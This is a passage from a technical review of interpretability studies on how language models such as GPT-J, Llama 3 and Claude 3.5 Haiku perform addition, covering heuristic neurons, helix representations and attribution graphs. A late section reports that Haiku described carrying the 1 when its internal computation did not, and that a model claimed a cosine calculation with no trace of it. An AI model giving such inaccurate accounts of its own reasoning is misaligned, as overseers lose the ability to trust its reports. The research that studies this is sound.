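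Du and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the sum from the activations of the 320 neurons. It was over 90% accurate, and its weights showed which neurons mattered most for each digit. To change a last digit from 6 to 7, for example, they set the 50 most important neurons for 6 to zero, then set the 50 most important for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

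Averaged over all pairs of digits, the method changed the last digit as intended in 81.4% of cases. It worked in 68.1% of cases for the tens digit, but in only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. Random damage would not produce chosen answers this often, so these neurons help determine individual digits.

Success depended on which digits they swapped. Changing a final 9 to 0 worked 99.4% of the time, but changing it to 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. If the ten digits were arranged in a circle, 9 would be next to 0 and opposite 4. Du and colleagues suggest a link between this pattern and the helix-shaped number representations described in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, where Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add with a version of the Clock algorithm.

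### Why some answers are wrong

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for why Llama 3 8B gets some of the prompts wrong. The model might have too few neurons whose rules fit those prompts, or those neurons might support the correct answer too weakly. The researchers compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly.

The prompts the model answered incorrectly had slightly more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. But the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher on the prompts it answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the main cause is weak support for the correct answer, because neurons either do not activate when they should or have output vectors that give that answer too little weight.

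The evidence for this is weak because the samples were small and the difference was slight. Also, a model gives a wrong answer only when that answer scores higher than the correct one, and Nikankin and colleagues did not report how much the same neurons contributed to the wrong answers. Du and colleagues corrected 213 of 388 wrong last digits by steering the neurons, which adds some support, but a strong enough push towards the right digit might correct an error whatever its cause.

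Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, because a bag of heuristics does not generalise perfectly. I think their results make this less convincing for numbers in the range they tested, since Llama 3 70B also uses heuristic neurons but gets 99% of subtractions and multiplications right. The concern is more serious for numbers outside that range, which their experiments did not cover.

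### How the heuristics develop during training

The toy model of Nanda and colleagues first memorised its training pairs and only later came to rely on the Clock. A language model might also replace one method of arithmetic with another during training. To find out, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B at intervals of 10,000 steps. The copies ran from step 23,000, the earliest that was reasonably good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000.

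Some of the final model's heuristic neurons already had the same labels at step 23,000, and this share grew gradually until the end of training.

The earlier checkpoints also had heuristic neurons that stopped serving as heuristics later in training. To see how much these mattered, Nikankin and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness at each checkpoint with all of its heuristic neurons, and then with only those that the final model shares. The shared neurons accounted for an average of 79% of the effect on faithfulness, so the others had been less important.

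Finally, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the second ablation experiment on each copy, removing 5, 10 or 25 neurons that matched the prompt from each layer. Accuracy dropped sharply every time, and with 25 removed per layer it was close to zero throughout training. If the model had a separate method that did not need these neurons, it should still have answered some prompts correctly. They conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

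That conclusion holds for a mechanism that bypasses the heuristic neurons, at least from step 23,000 onwards. The experiment cannot detect an algorithm that works through those neurons, and it does not cover the first sixth of training. Pythia is also a poor test case because even at the end of training it answers only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly. A model that learned to add reliably might develop differently.

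### Human categories and multi-digit tokens

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. One is that they chose the types of rule themselves, from patterns that people can recognise, and the network's computation may not be organised in the same way. Du and colleagues' results show how much the choice of categories matters. They used the same 0.6 threshold but allowed only rules about a single digit of the answer, and labelled 66 of their 320 neurons, about 20%. Yet the activations of all 320 together predicted each digit with over 90% accuracy, so many neurons must carry some information about a digit without matching any one digit closely.

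In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons of Llama 3 8B differently, by whether their activation depends on the units, tens or hundreds digits of the two numbers. They then ran a sum such as 347 + 231 and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512. If the group handles only the units, the answer should change from 578 to 573, because the second sum, 773, ends in 3.

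The answer changed to the intended number in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Averaged over all pairs of sums, the probability of the intended number rose more than that of any other mixture of the two answers. None of these sums involved a carry, so the digits did not affect one another.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons belong to these digit groups. For example, a neuron that responds to even answers depends only on the units digit, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 depends only on the hundreds digit. When they plotted the top neurons in each group against the digits, they found both kinds of neuron in the expected groups.

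This would make the bag more orderly than its name implies, but it can't account for every rule. A neuron that detects answers between 150 and 180 needs both the hundreds and the tens digit, and one that detects multiples of 13 needs all three digits. Baeumel and colleagues describe their comparison as preliminary. Their groups are also far larger than the circuits of Nikankin and colleagues. On average, about 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to a digit group, compared with the 1.5% that were enough for high faithfulness, so sensitivity to a digit is evidently much more common than a large effect on the answer.

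The second limit is that all four models have tokens for multi-digit numbers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that written methods of arithmetic depend on splitting numbers into digits, so models that read and write one digit at a time might work differently.

Baeumel and colleagues also examined one such model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. It writes the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer first, and at that step they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit but none for the units digit. Llama 3 8B produces all three digits in one step, so it needs all three groups at once. At least part of the mechanism therefore depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens.

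### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

All of these experiments used bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =", so the neurons might be specific to that format, or they might take part whenever the model does the same calculation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. It tested Llama 3 8B and two smaller models from the same family, with three billion and one billion weights.

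The format of a problem can greatly affect accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9% of a set of multiplications when they were written as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. The smallest model solved 73.3%, 21.0% and 48.2%, respectively.

Naganna and colleagues listed the most important neurons for each format separately and looked for those on all three lists. In Llama 3 8B, 784 neurons were on all three lists for addition. The lists agreed best when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and longer lists included more neurons specific to one format.

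They then kept only the shared neurons in the later MLPs, setting the others to their average values. The model performed almost as well as the full model on addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed larger sets of neurons. Removing only the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only if the rest of the model has already processed the prompt.

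In another experiment, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, only at the last position. When the failed prompt was in symbols, this corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications. Division improved by about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

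Naganna and colleagues infer that the failures come from different activations in the same circuit, not from different circuits. The experiment shows that these neurons have the same effect on the answer whatever the format. But the copied activations come from a run that had already reached the correct answer, so they may just carry that answer into the failed run. The original error could have happened earlier, for instance while the model was collecting the two numbers. Naganna and colleagues mention that the route Mamidanna and colleagues found, by which numbers reach the last token, does not work for word problems or code. The formats therefore seem to share neurons near the end of the calculation, but not all the earlier steps.

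The shared neurons also had similar labels in each format, though seldom identical ones. Naganna and colleagues applied the matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues and grouped the labels into families, such as ranges of the answer or residues of one of the numbers. They counted how many of the labelled neurons had exactly the same set of families in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, the share was 53.9% for addition but only 20% to 25% for the other operations, and it averaged 30.6% across all operations. Randomly shuffling the labels gave 1% to 5%.

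Exact matching is strict, since a neuron with three families fails if one is missing in a single format. A measure that credits partial agreement averaged 0.75 between pairs of formats, where 1 means identical sets. Among the shared neurons, 594 of 784 had a label for addition and 424 of 768 for division. Exact matches were less common in the smallest model, at 36.0% for addition and 7.9% for subtraction.

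## Rotation on a helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied Llama 3.1 8B and two of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They gave a very different account, in which the models place numbers on a helix, a curve that circles around while moving along a line, and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. If they are right, training on general text produced much the same method as training only on addition modulo 113.

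GPT-J, Pythia and Llama were tested on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so that every answer fits in one token. The models did much better with a short instruction, so each prompt for GPT-J and Pythia began with "Output ONLY a number." and each prompt for Llama began with a sentence introducing a correct addition problem. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the sums, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. GPT-J had scored 23% in the tests of Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and no instruction.

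Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J because its neurons are easier to interpret than Llama's. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. Llama has gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums, pass one through such a function, and multiply the output by the other sum.

### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at GPT-J's state at a number token after the first layer. Across about 360 numbers, the Fourier spectrum of these states had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as in the models Zhou and colleagues studied. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they included one more number, so Kantamneni and Tegmark treated the spectrum as preliminary evidence.

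They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, the position along the main direction rose almost linearly. It jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

To capture both patterns, they modelled the state at the token for a number a as

state(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C converts these nine values into a vector of 4,096 entries. An ordinary helix has one line and one circle, whereas this generalised helix has four circles that share a line. They chose period 100 partly because long waves were strong in the spectrum and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

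The table shows what the formula assigns to 37 and to two other numbers. Each pair gives a cosine and a sine.

| Part of the helix | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.73, 0.68) | (−0.98, 0.19) |

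The numbers 37 and 38 are close together on the line and the largest circle, but well apart on the smaller ones. 37 and 47 coincide on the three smaller circles, so only the line and the largest circle separate them. All four circles repeat after 100, so only the line in the formula would separate 37 from 137. This matters for the sums, which go up to 198, but not for the numbers being added, which are all below 100.

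Kantamneni and Tegmark found C by reducing the states to their 100 main directions, fitting the nine values to the reduced states by linear regression, and converting the result back to the full 4,096 entries.

### Patching the fit into the model

Because a close fit might describe something that GPT-J does not use, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fit itself into the model. For example, they would run "14 + 25 =" and replace the state at 14 with the vector that the formula gives for 37. If the model uses what the helix captures, the logit of 62, the answer to 37 + 25, should rise. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly.

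They compared the helix with four alternatives. One was the complete saved state for 37, which shows how large the effect can normally get. The others were the state's first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a degree-nine polynomial. They repeated the comparison on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise in the logit at any layer.

| Task | Complete state | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial |
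|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix produced 86% of the effect of the complete state, compared with 74% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a strong baseline because it keeps the nine directions in which the real states vary most, whatever shape they form. The circles alone produced 82%, so most of the useful information is periodic.

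The helix did worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation. Division is the only task where the polynomial did as well as the helix, perhaps because a rounded quotient depends mainly on how large the number is. The equation only requires GPT-J to repeat a, yet the helix produced 68% of the full effect, so the state must contain information about the number that the nine values leave out. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition but may use additional structure for other tasks.

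Several checks support the result for addition:

- When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, it still did better than PCA.
- When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything.
- Removing the helix's few directions from the state at a harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state.
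- The fit also worked at the second number, and in Pythia and Llama.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the curve is continuous. They fitted a helix with only the period-100 circle to the numbers not ending in 3, then placed 3, 13, 23 and so on in the same space. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. They count this as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, that language models store every feature as a single direction.

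### From two helices to a sum

At the equals sign, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helices for a, b and a + b. At some layers, patching in the nine-value helix for a + b alone restored the answer better than patching in the 27 main PCA directions. This is their main evidence that the helix of the sum is central to the computation. They propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0 to 27, adds in four steps:

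1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with some help from attention heads, combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads convert this helix into logits.

For 37 + 25, 37 is at 252 degrees on the period-10 circle and 25 is at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of numbers ending in 2. On the period-100 circle, 133.2 and 90 degrees add up to 223.2 degrees, the position of 62. The line also has to encode the sum's size, since 162 has the same position as 62 on every circle.

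**Attention heads.** Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the heads one at a time and ranked them by their effect. The top 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads together had 84% of the effect of all of them. They also used path patching, which measures how much of a component's effect goes straight to the logits and how much passes through later components. On this basis, they sorted the 20 heads into three groups:

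| Heads | Number | Usual layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 11 | 9–14 | Helices for a and b, used mainly by later MLPs |
| Answer heads | 5 | 24–26 | Helix for a + b, sent to the logits |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | All three helices, used by later MLPs |

To test the grouping, they replaced each head's output with the helices listed for its group and let the answer heads affect only the logits, not later components. This preserved almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs. Only the mixed heads could be helping to construct the sum, so most of the construction must happen in the MLPs.

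Eleven of the 28 MLPs, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, accounted for 95% of the combined effect. Up to layer 18, the helix for a + b fits their outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later components. From layer 19 onwards, the fit gets worse and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. The boundary between steps 3 and 4 is based on this change.

**Neurons.** Patching every neuron individually would have taken too long, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient. They kept the top 4,587, about 1% of the total, and set the others to their average values. GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They then described the input to each of these neurons, before its fixed function, with the formula

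N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ t + Σ_T c_T,ₜ cos(2π(t − d_T,ₜ)/T) ],

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The formula has 27 adjustable constants per neuron, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers. When they replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The fits were generally better for neurons with larger effects.

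The fitted inputs depended mainly on the waves in a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mainly on the waves in a + b in later layers. This matches the two groups of MLPs that Kantamneni and Tegmark had found from the MLPs' outputs. The match is good evidence for the order of the steps, but the fit does not account for a quarter of the performance, so the neurons also respond to patterns that are not in the formula.

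### Why GPT-J is often wrong by ten

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, its answer was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Forgetting to carry would make an answer ten too low, but only when the last digits of the two numbers add up to at least ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for the answers that were ten too low to come from such sums, so they rejected forgotten carries as the explanation.

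They instead attribute the errors to the last step, in which the model turns the helix into logits. They applied the logit lens to the 693 neurons that account for 80% of the direct effect on the logits. Most of these neurons raise and lower the logits of numbers at regular intervals. In the model's final logits, the strongest period is most often 10, so numbers ten above or below the right answer also score highly. The logits also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common.

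Many of the neurons also affected the logits with a period of 200. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this separates answers below 100 from those above, which the four circles cannot do.

However, the neurons' effects on the logits were too complicated for simple sines and cosines to describe well. A few cosines closely describe the logits in Nanda and colleagues' toy model, so its final step is much better understood than GPT-J's.

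### Whether this is the Clock algorithm

The most important gap is in step 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs take in the helices for a and b and output a helix for a + b, but they don't show how. They suspect that GPT-J uses the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate this calculation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark still call the method the Clock because they regard constructing the helix of the sum as the core of that algorithm. In a post about the paper, they compare going from the cosines of a and b to the cosine of a + b to adding angles on a clock face. They also point out that Nanda and colleagues, like them, could not isolate this trigonometric step, though Nanda and colleagues had somewhat more evidence for it, including two attention heads that multiply waves in the two inputs. The neuron fits in GPT-J describe what goes into the neurons and don't provide direct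 evidence of multiplication.

The helix for a + b is also compatible with the Pizza algorithm, which ends with the angle of the sum, as the Clock does. By Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' definitions, a Clock network has already added the angles when attention finishes, while a Pizza network has only added the two positions as vectors. GPT-J's copying heads deliver separate helices for a and b, so GPT-J does not look like a Clock under this definition. Nor is it clearly a Pizza, which needs both numbers to use the same directions at the last token. The toy network studied by He and colleagues shows that neurons can turn a sum of two waves into a wave in a + b without a separate multiplication step. The helix for a + b is therefore stronger evidence for addition on circles in general than for the Clock in particular.

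Kantamneni and Tegmark also ask why a model would use circles when it could add positions along a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on this line and choosing the nearest number. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 still means a typical error of about 1.6 per number, which is enough to make most sums wrong.

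Circles can help because neighbouring numbers are far apart on small circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to people using decimal digits instead of a slide rule. The experiment is a good argument that GPT-J does not add using a line alone. It does not favour the Clock over the Pizza or heuristic neurons, since both of those could also combine a rough size with an exact last digit.

### Weaker results in Llama

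The helix of the sum restores the answer much less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J or Pythia, even though Llama is the most accurate of the three and the helix works at the tokens for the numbers being added. Kantamneni and Tegmark also observe that some of the Llama 3 8B neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues respond in ways they did not see in GPT-J. They think it likely that Llama uses a modified method and that language models generally combine several methods of addition.

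They suggest that gated neurons may explain the difference. But a gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, and the angle-addition identities require multiplication, so gating could just as well make the Clock easier to implement. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since traced part of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 gated neurons that work on separate periods, so the weak fit is not evidence that Llama doesn't use periodic features.

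*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested the geometry again in the same three models, using addition and multiplication of numbers below 100. It located the directions that encode quantities such as the sum, the carry and individual digits at the final equals sign, then compared several possible shapes for each quantity using a method that penalises unnecessary flexibility. Across 1,457 comparisons, the best shape was a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) in 1,208, a torus in 230 and a plain helix with a single circle in only two.

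Kumar and colleagues regard this as refining the helix account, not contradicting it. Their candidates did not include the four-circle helix, so they did not test Kantamneni and Tegmark's exact formula. Most comparisons also used many sums, so even a small but consistent change in radius could favour the ribbon.

They also measured how much the shapes matter to the answer. They replaced the part of the state in the directions that encode a quantity with its average, and then did the same for only the directions that the shape occupies, of which there are at most five. These are the average changes in accuracy for addition:

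| Model | All directions for the quantity | Only the shape's directions | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | −21.5 points | −15.0 points | 70% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −15.5 points | −6.7 points | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.3 points | −2.0 points | 32% |

The figures are averages over many quantities, so they do not measure the helix of the sum alone. Still, the shapes matter most in GPT-J and least in Llama, which agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's results. In GPT-J, removing all the directions for a quantity did the most damage at layer 14, where they say the MLPs start to construct the sum.

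A shape found for one quantity may come from another. For example, the last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of the two numbers being added. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. In 81% of 1,330 cases it did not, and they classed those shapes as inherited. They never found a shape that belonged to an answer digit or a carry in its own right, although they sometimes found one for the sum or the numbers being added. For some quantities, an inherited shape is almost guaranteed because another quantity on the list determines them completely. Still, these results mean that a circle for the answer's last digit at the equals sign is not, on its own, evidence that the model represents that digit separately.

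## Parallel routes to a sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The studies so far examined language models whose weights anyone can download. In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on its own commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduces a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt and uses it to study how Haiku adds two-digit numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines what the same addition features do in other kinds of text. According to the papers, Haiku works out the rough size of a sum and its last digit separately, much as GPT-2-XL seemed to, and then combines them.

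### From a replacement model to a graph

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of the connections between neurons hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs. It has 30 million units, called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. An active feature contributes to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training penalised active features as well as errors, so on average only 235 features are active per token. People can often recognise what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it.

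Putting these features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which only approximates the original. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that supply whatever the features miss, and they fix the attention patterns at the values from Haiku's own run. On that one prompt, the corrected replacement then matches the original model's activations and output exactly. It also has a convenient property. The direct influence of feature s on feature t is

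(activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

and the input to t is simply the sum of all such influences, including those from error nodes and from the tokens of the prompt.

In an attribution graph, each active feature is a node and each influence is an arrow, so a researcher can trace an answer back to the prompt. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

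Labelling features is easier for addition than for most tasks because the researchers can run every case. They gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" with numbers from 0 to 99. They then plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign against the two numbers, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. Features that depend on the sum again appear as diagonal bands, and those that depend on the last digits appear as regular grids of points.

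### Two routes for 36 + 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, features first separate out properties of each number, such as its last digit and its approximate size. The next features combine properties of both numbers, and later ones represent properties of the sum. These are some of the labels along the two routes:

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
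| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| The sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Both routes feed into features for sums that end in 95, and these features raise the logit of 95. Ameisen and colleagues split the size route into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision path, so their diagram has three paths.

The size estimate can be slightly wrong without causing an error. An estimate of 92, for example, is three away from 95 and seven away from 85, the two nearest numbers ending in 5. Once the last digit is known, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it. The tens digits alone would leave both 85 and 95 possible, so the estimate must also take some account of the last digits, as the features for numbers near 36 and near 60 do.

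Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle row lookup table features because each connects a pair of input properties to a property of the sum. The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the researchers could see no smaller steps by which it adds the two numbers.

A simple argument explains why the model needs this middle stage. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form g(a) + h(b), one term for each number. Suppose it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because

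[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)],

at least one of the two inputs on the right must also pass the threshold. The feature is then active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well, so it cannot detect sums of exactly 5. Lookup features get round this by first detecting narrower combinations, which later features can pool.

The argument holds for the transcoder's features and for ordinary neurons, but not for gated neurons like those in Llama. A gated neuron multiplies two sums, and one could rise above zero just below 5 while the other falls below zero just above 5. Some of the lookup stage may therefore reflect the transcoder's design as well as the language model's.

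To see whether the same structure extends beyond one sum, Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Most of the connections made sense given what the features responded to. For example, features that favour numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. A smaller 18-layer model had a similar structure.

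Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the very last layers. Many of the other features looked like the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues described. Ameisen and colleagues accept that description but add the connections between features, and suggest the term "graph of heuristics" instead of "bag of heuristics". "Bag" implies that each rule contributes to the answer independently, whereas many features here mainly supply input to other features.

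### Suppressing parts of each route

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. They set the activations of a group of features to the negative of their original values and recorded the effects on later features and on the answer.

Suppressing the last-digit features of either number also suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features weakened the size route without affecting the last-digit route.

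The answers changed too. With the features for a final 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. One would expect this if the size route still gave a sum in the nineties and the last-digit route added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. In both cases, however, only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate routes compute the two digits.

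Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 instead spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5. This fits the graph well, since a size estimate that narrow would be enough to choose among numbers with the same last digit. Suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread the predictions over a wider band.

Changes in the answer are better evidence than changes in other features. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are guaranteed to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to effects on the model's output. The published interventions on explicit sums use a single prompt, so they show that Haiku can add this way but do not measure how consistently it does.

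### The same lookup outside explicit sums

Lindsey and colleagues searched a large collection of ordinary text for passages that activate the lookup feature for 6 and 9. Many contained no plus sign or request to add anything, but they often gave a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

One passage was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements. Each measurement period lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the feature was most active where the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 ended at minute 45. Another was a table of business costs, in which the total rose from $26,880 to $35,820. In thousands, this is 26 plus about 9.

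The third kind of passage was the academic citation. A 1995 article in the journal *Polymer* appeared in volume 36. A journal that publishes one volume a year, starting in 1960, publishes volume 36 in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Haiku predicts the year in such a citation, five of the features it uses for simple sums are active. They work together with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

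Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on this citation. Suppressing the lookup feature changed the predicted year, mostly by affecting later features for the sum. When they replaced it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8 because 9 + 9 = 18. This is stronger evidence than the result of 98 for 36 + 59, because the new digit could be predicted in advance from the replacement feature.

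So Haiku does not have a separate addition mechanism for each format. Naganna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the later neurons in Llama, but they compared only problems that ask for a calculation. In the citation, the model also has to recognise that addition would help and find a number, 1959, that is not in the text. Lindsey and colleagues did not work out how the model does either of these things. They also do not report how often the feature is active when no sum is relevant, so we know more about its range of uses than about its precision.

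Haiku can also use a lookup result in a further calculation. It correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, although the features for 4 + 5 push it to answer 9. Other features respond to the type of expression and indicate that a multiplication remains. When these are active, the features for 4 + 5 also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate value. Lindsey and colleagues suggest, based on one graph, that the model reuses the same basic calculations in many circuits in this way.

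### The model's explanation of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got 95. It described column addition, including carrying the 1. They traced the answer 95 in this exchange and found the same features as in the shorter prompt, including the lookup features and the estimate of the sum's size.

The reply is partly accurate, since the last-digit route does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But in the graph, the model estimates the whole sum instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens digits. The graph is incomplete, so the model could also be carrying somewhere the graph doesn't show. Still, the reply leaves out the estimation route entirely, and interventions on the same sum confirm that this route affects the answer.

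Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. Haiku learned to explain addition from human-written explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions, so its explanation need not describe its calculation.

A model's explanation of its arithmetic sometimes matches its calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that when the model wrote out its working for a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, it had features for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When the model wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of the calculation. A model's account of its arithmetic therefore needs to be checked, and it may be inaccurate for short sums like 36 + 59.

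### How much of the model the graphs capture

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes and present them as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

The graphs also describe a replacement model that stands in for Haiku. Its transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%, and even a good reconstruction could come from a different mechanism. In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder, used without error nodes, led to the same next token as the original on only half of a set of varied prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made small changes to the original and to the corrected replacement and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably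 similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. This is a reason to trust individual links in the addition graph more than long chains of them.

The method also fixes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information attention heads move but not why they move it. This may be a minor problem for addition, since most of the interesting steps seem to happen in the MLPs, but it makes the method nearly useless for some other tasks, such as choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question.

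The feature labels can also be wrong. The researchers made numerous labelling mistakes before they plotted the features over all 10,000 sums. For example, they labelled a lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. Few other tasks allow such a complete check. Interpreting a graph also took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the Haiku experiments because the model's weights are not public. They can, however, apply the method to other models with a library that Anthropic released in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interactive graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

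Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons included a growing need to detect and investigate misbehaviour in current models, and a concern that models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down, so people who read only their output may miss problems.

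## Numbers longer than one token and the problem of carrying

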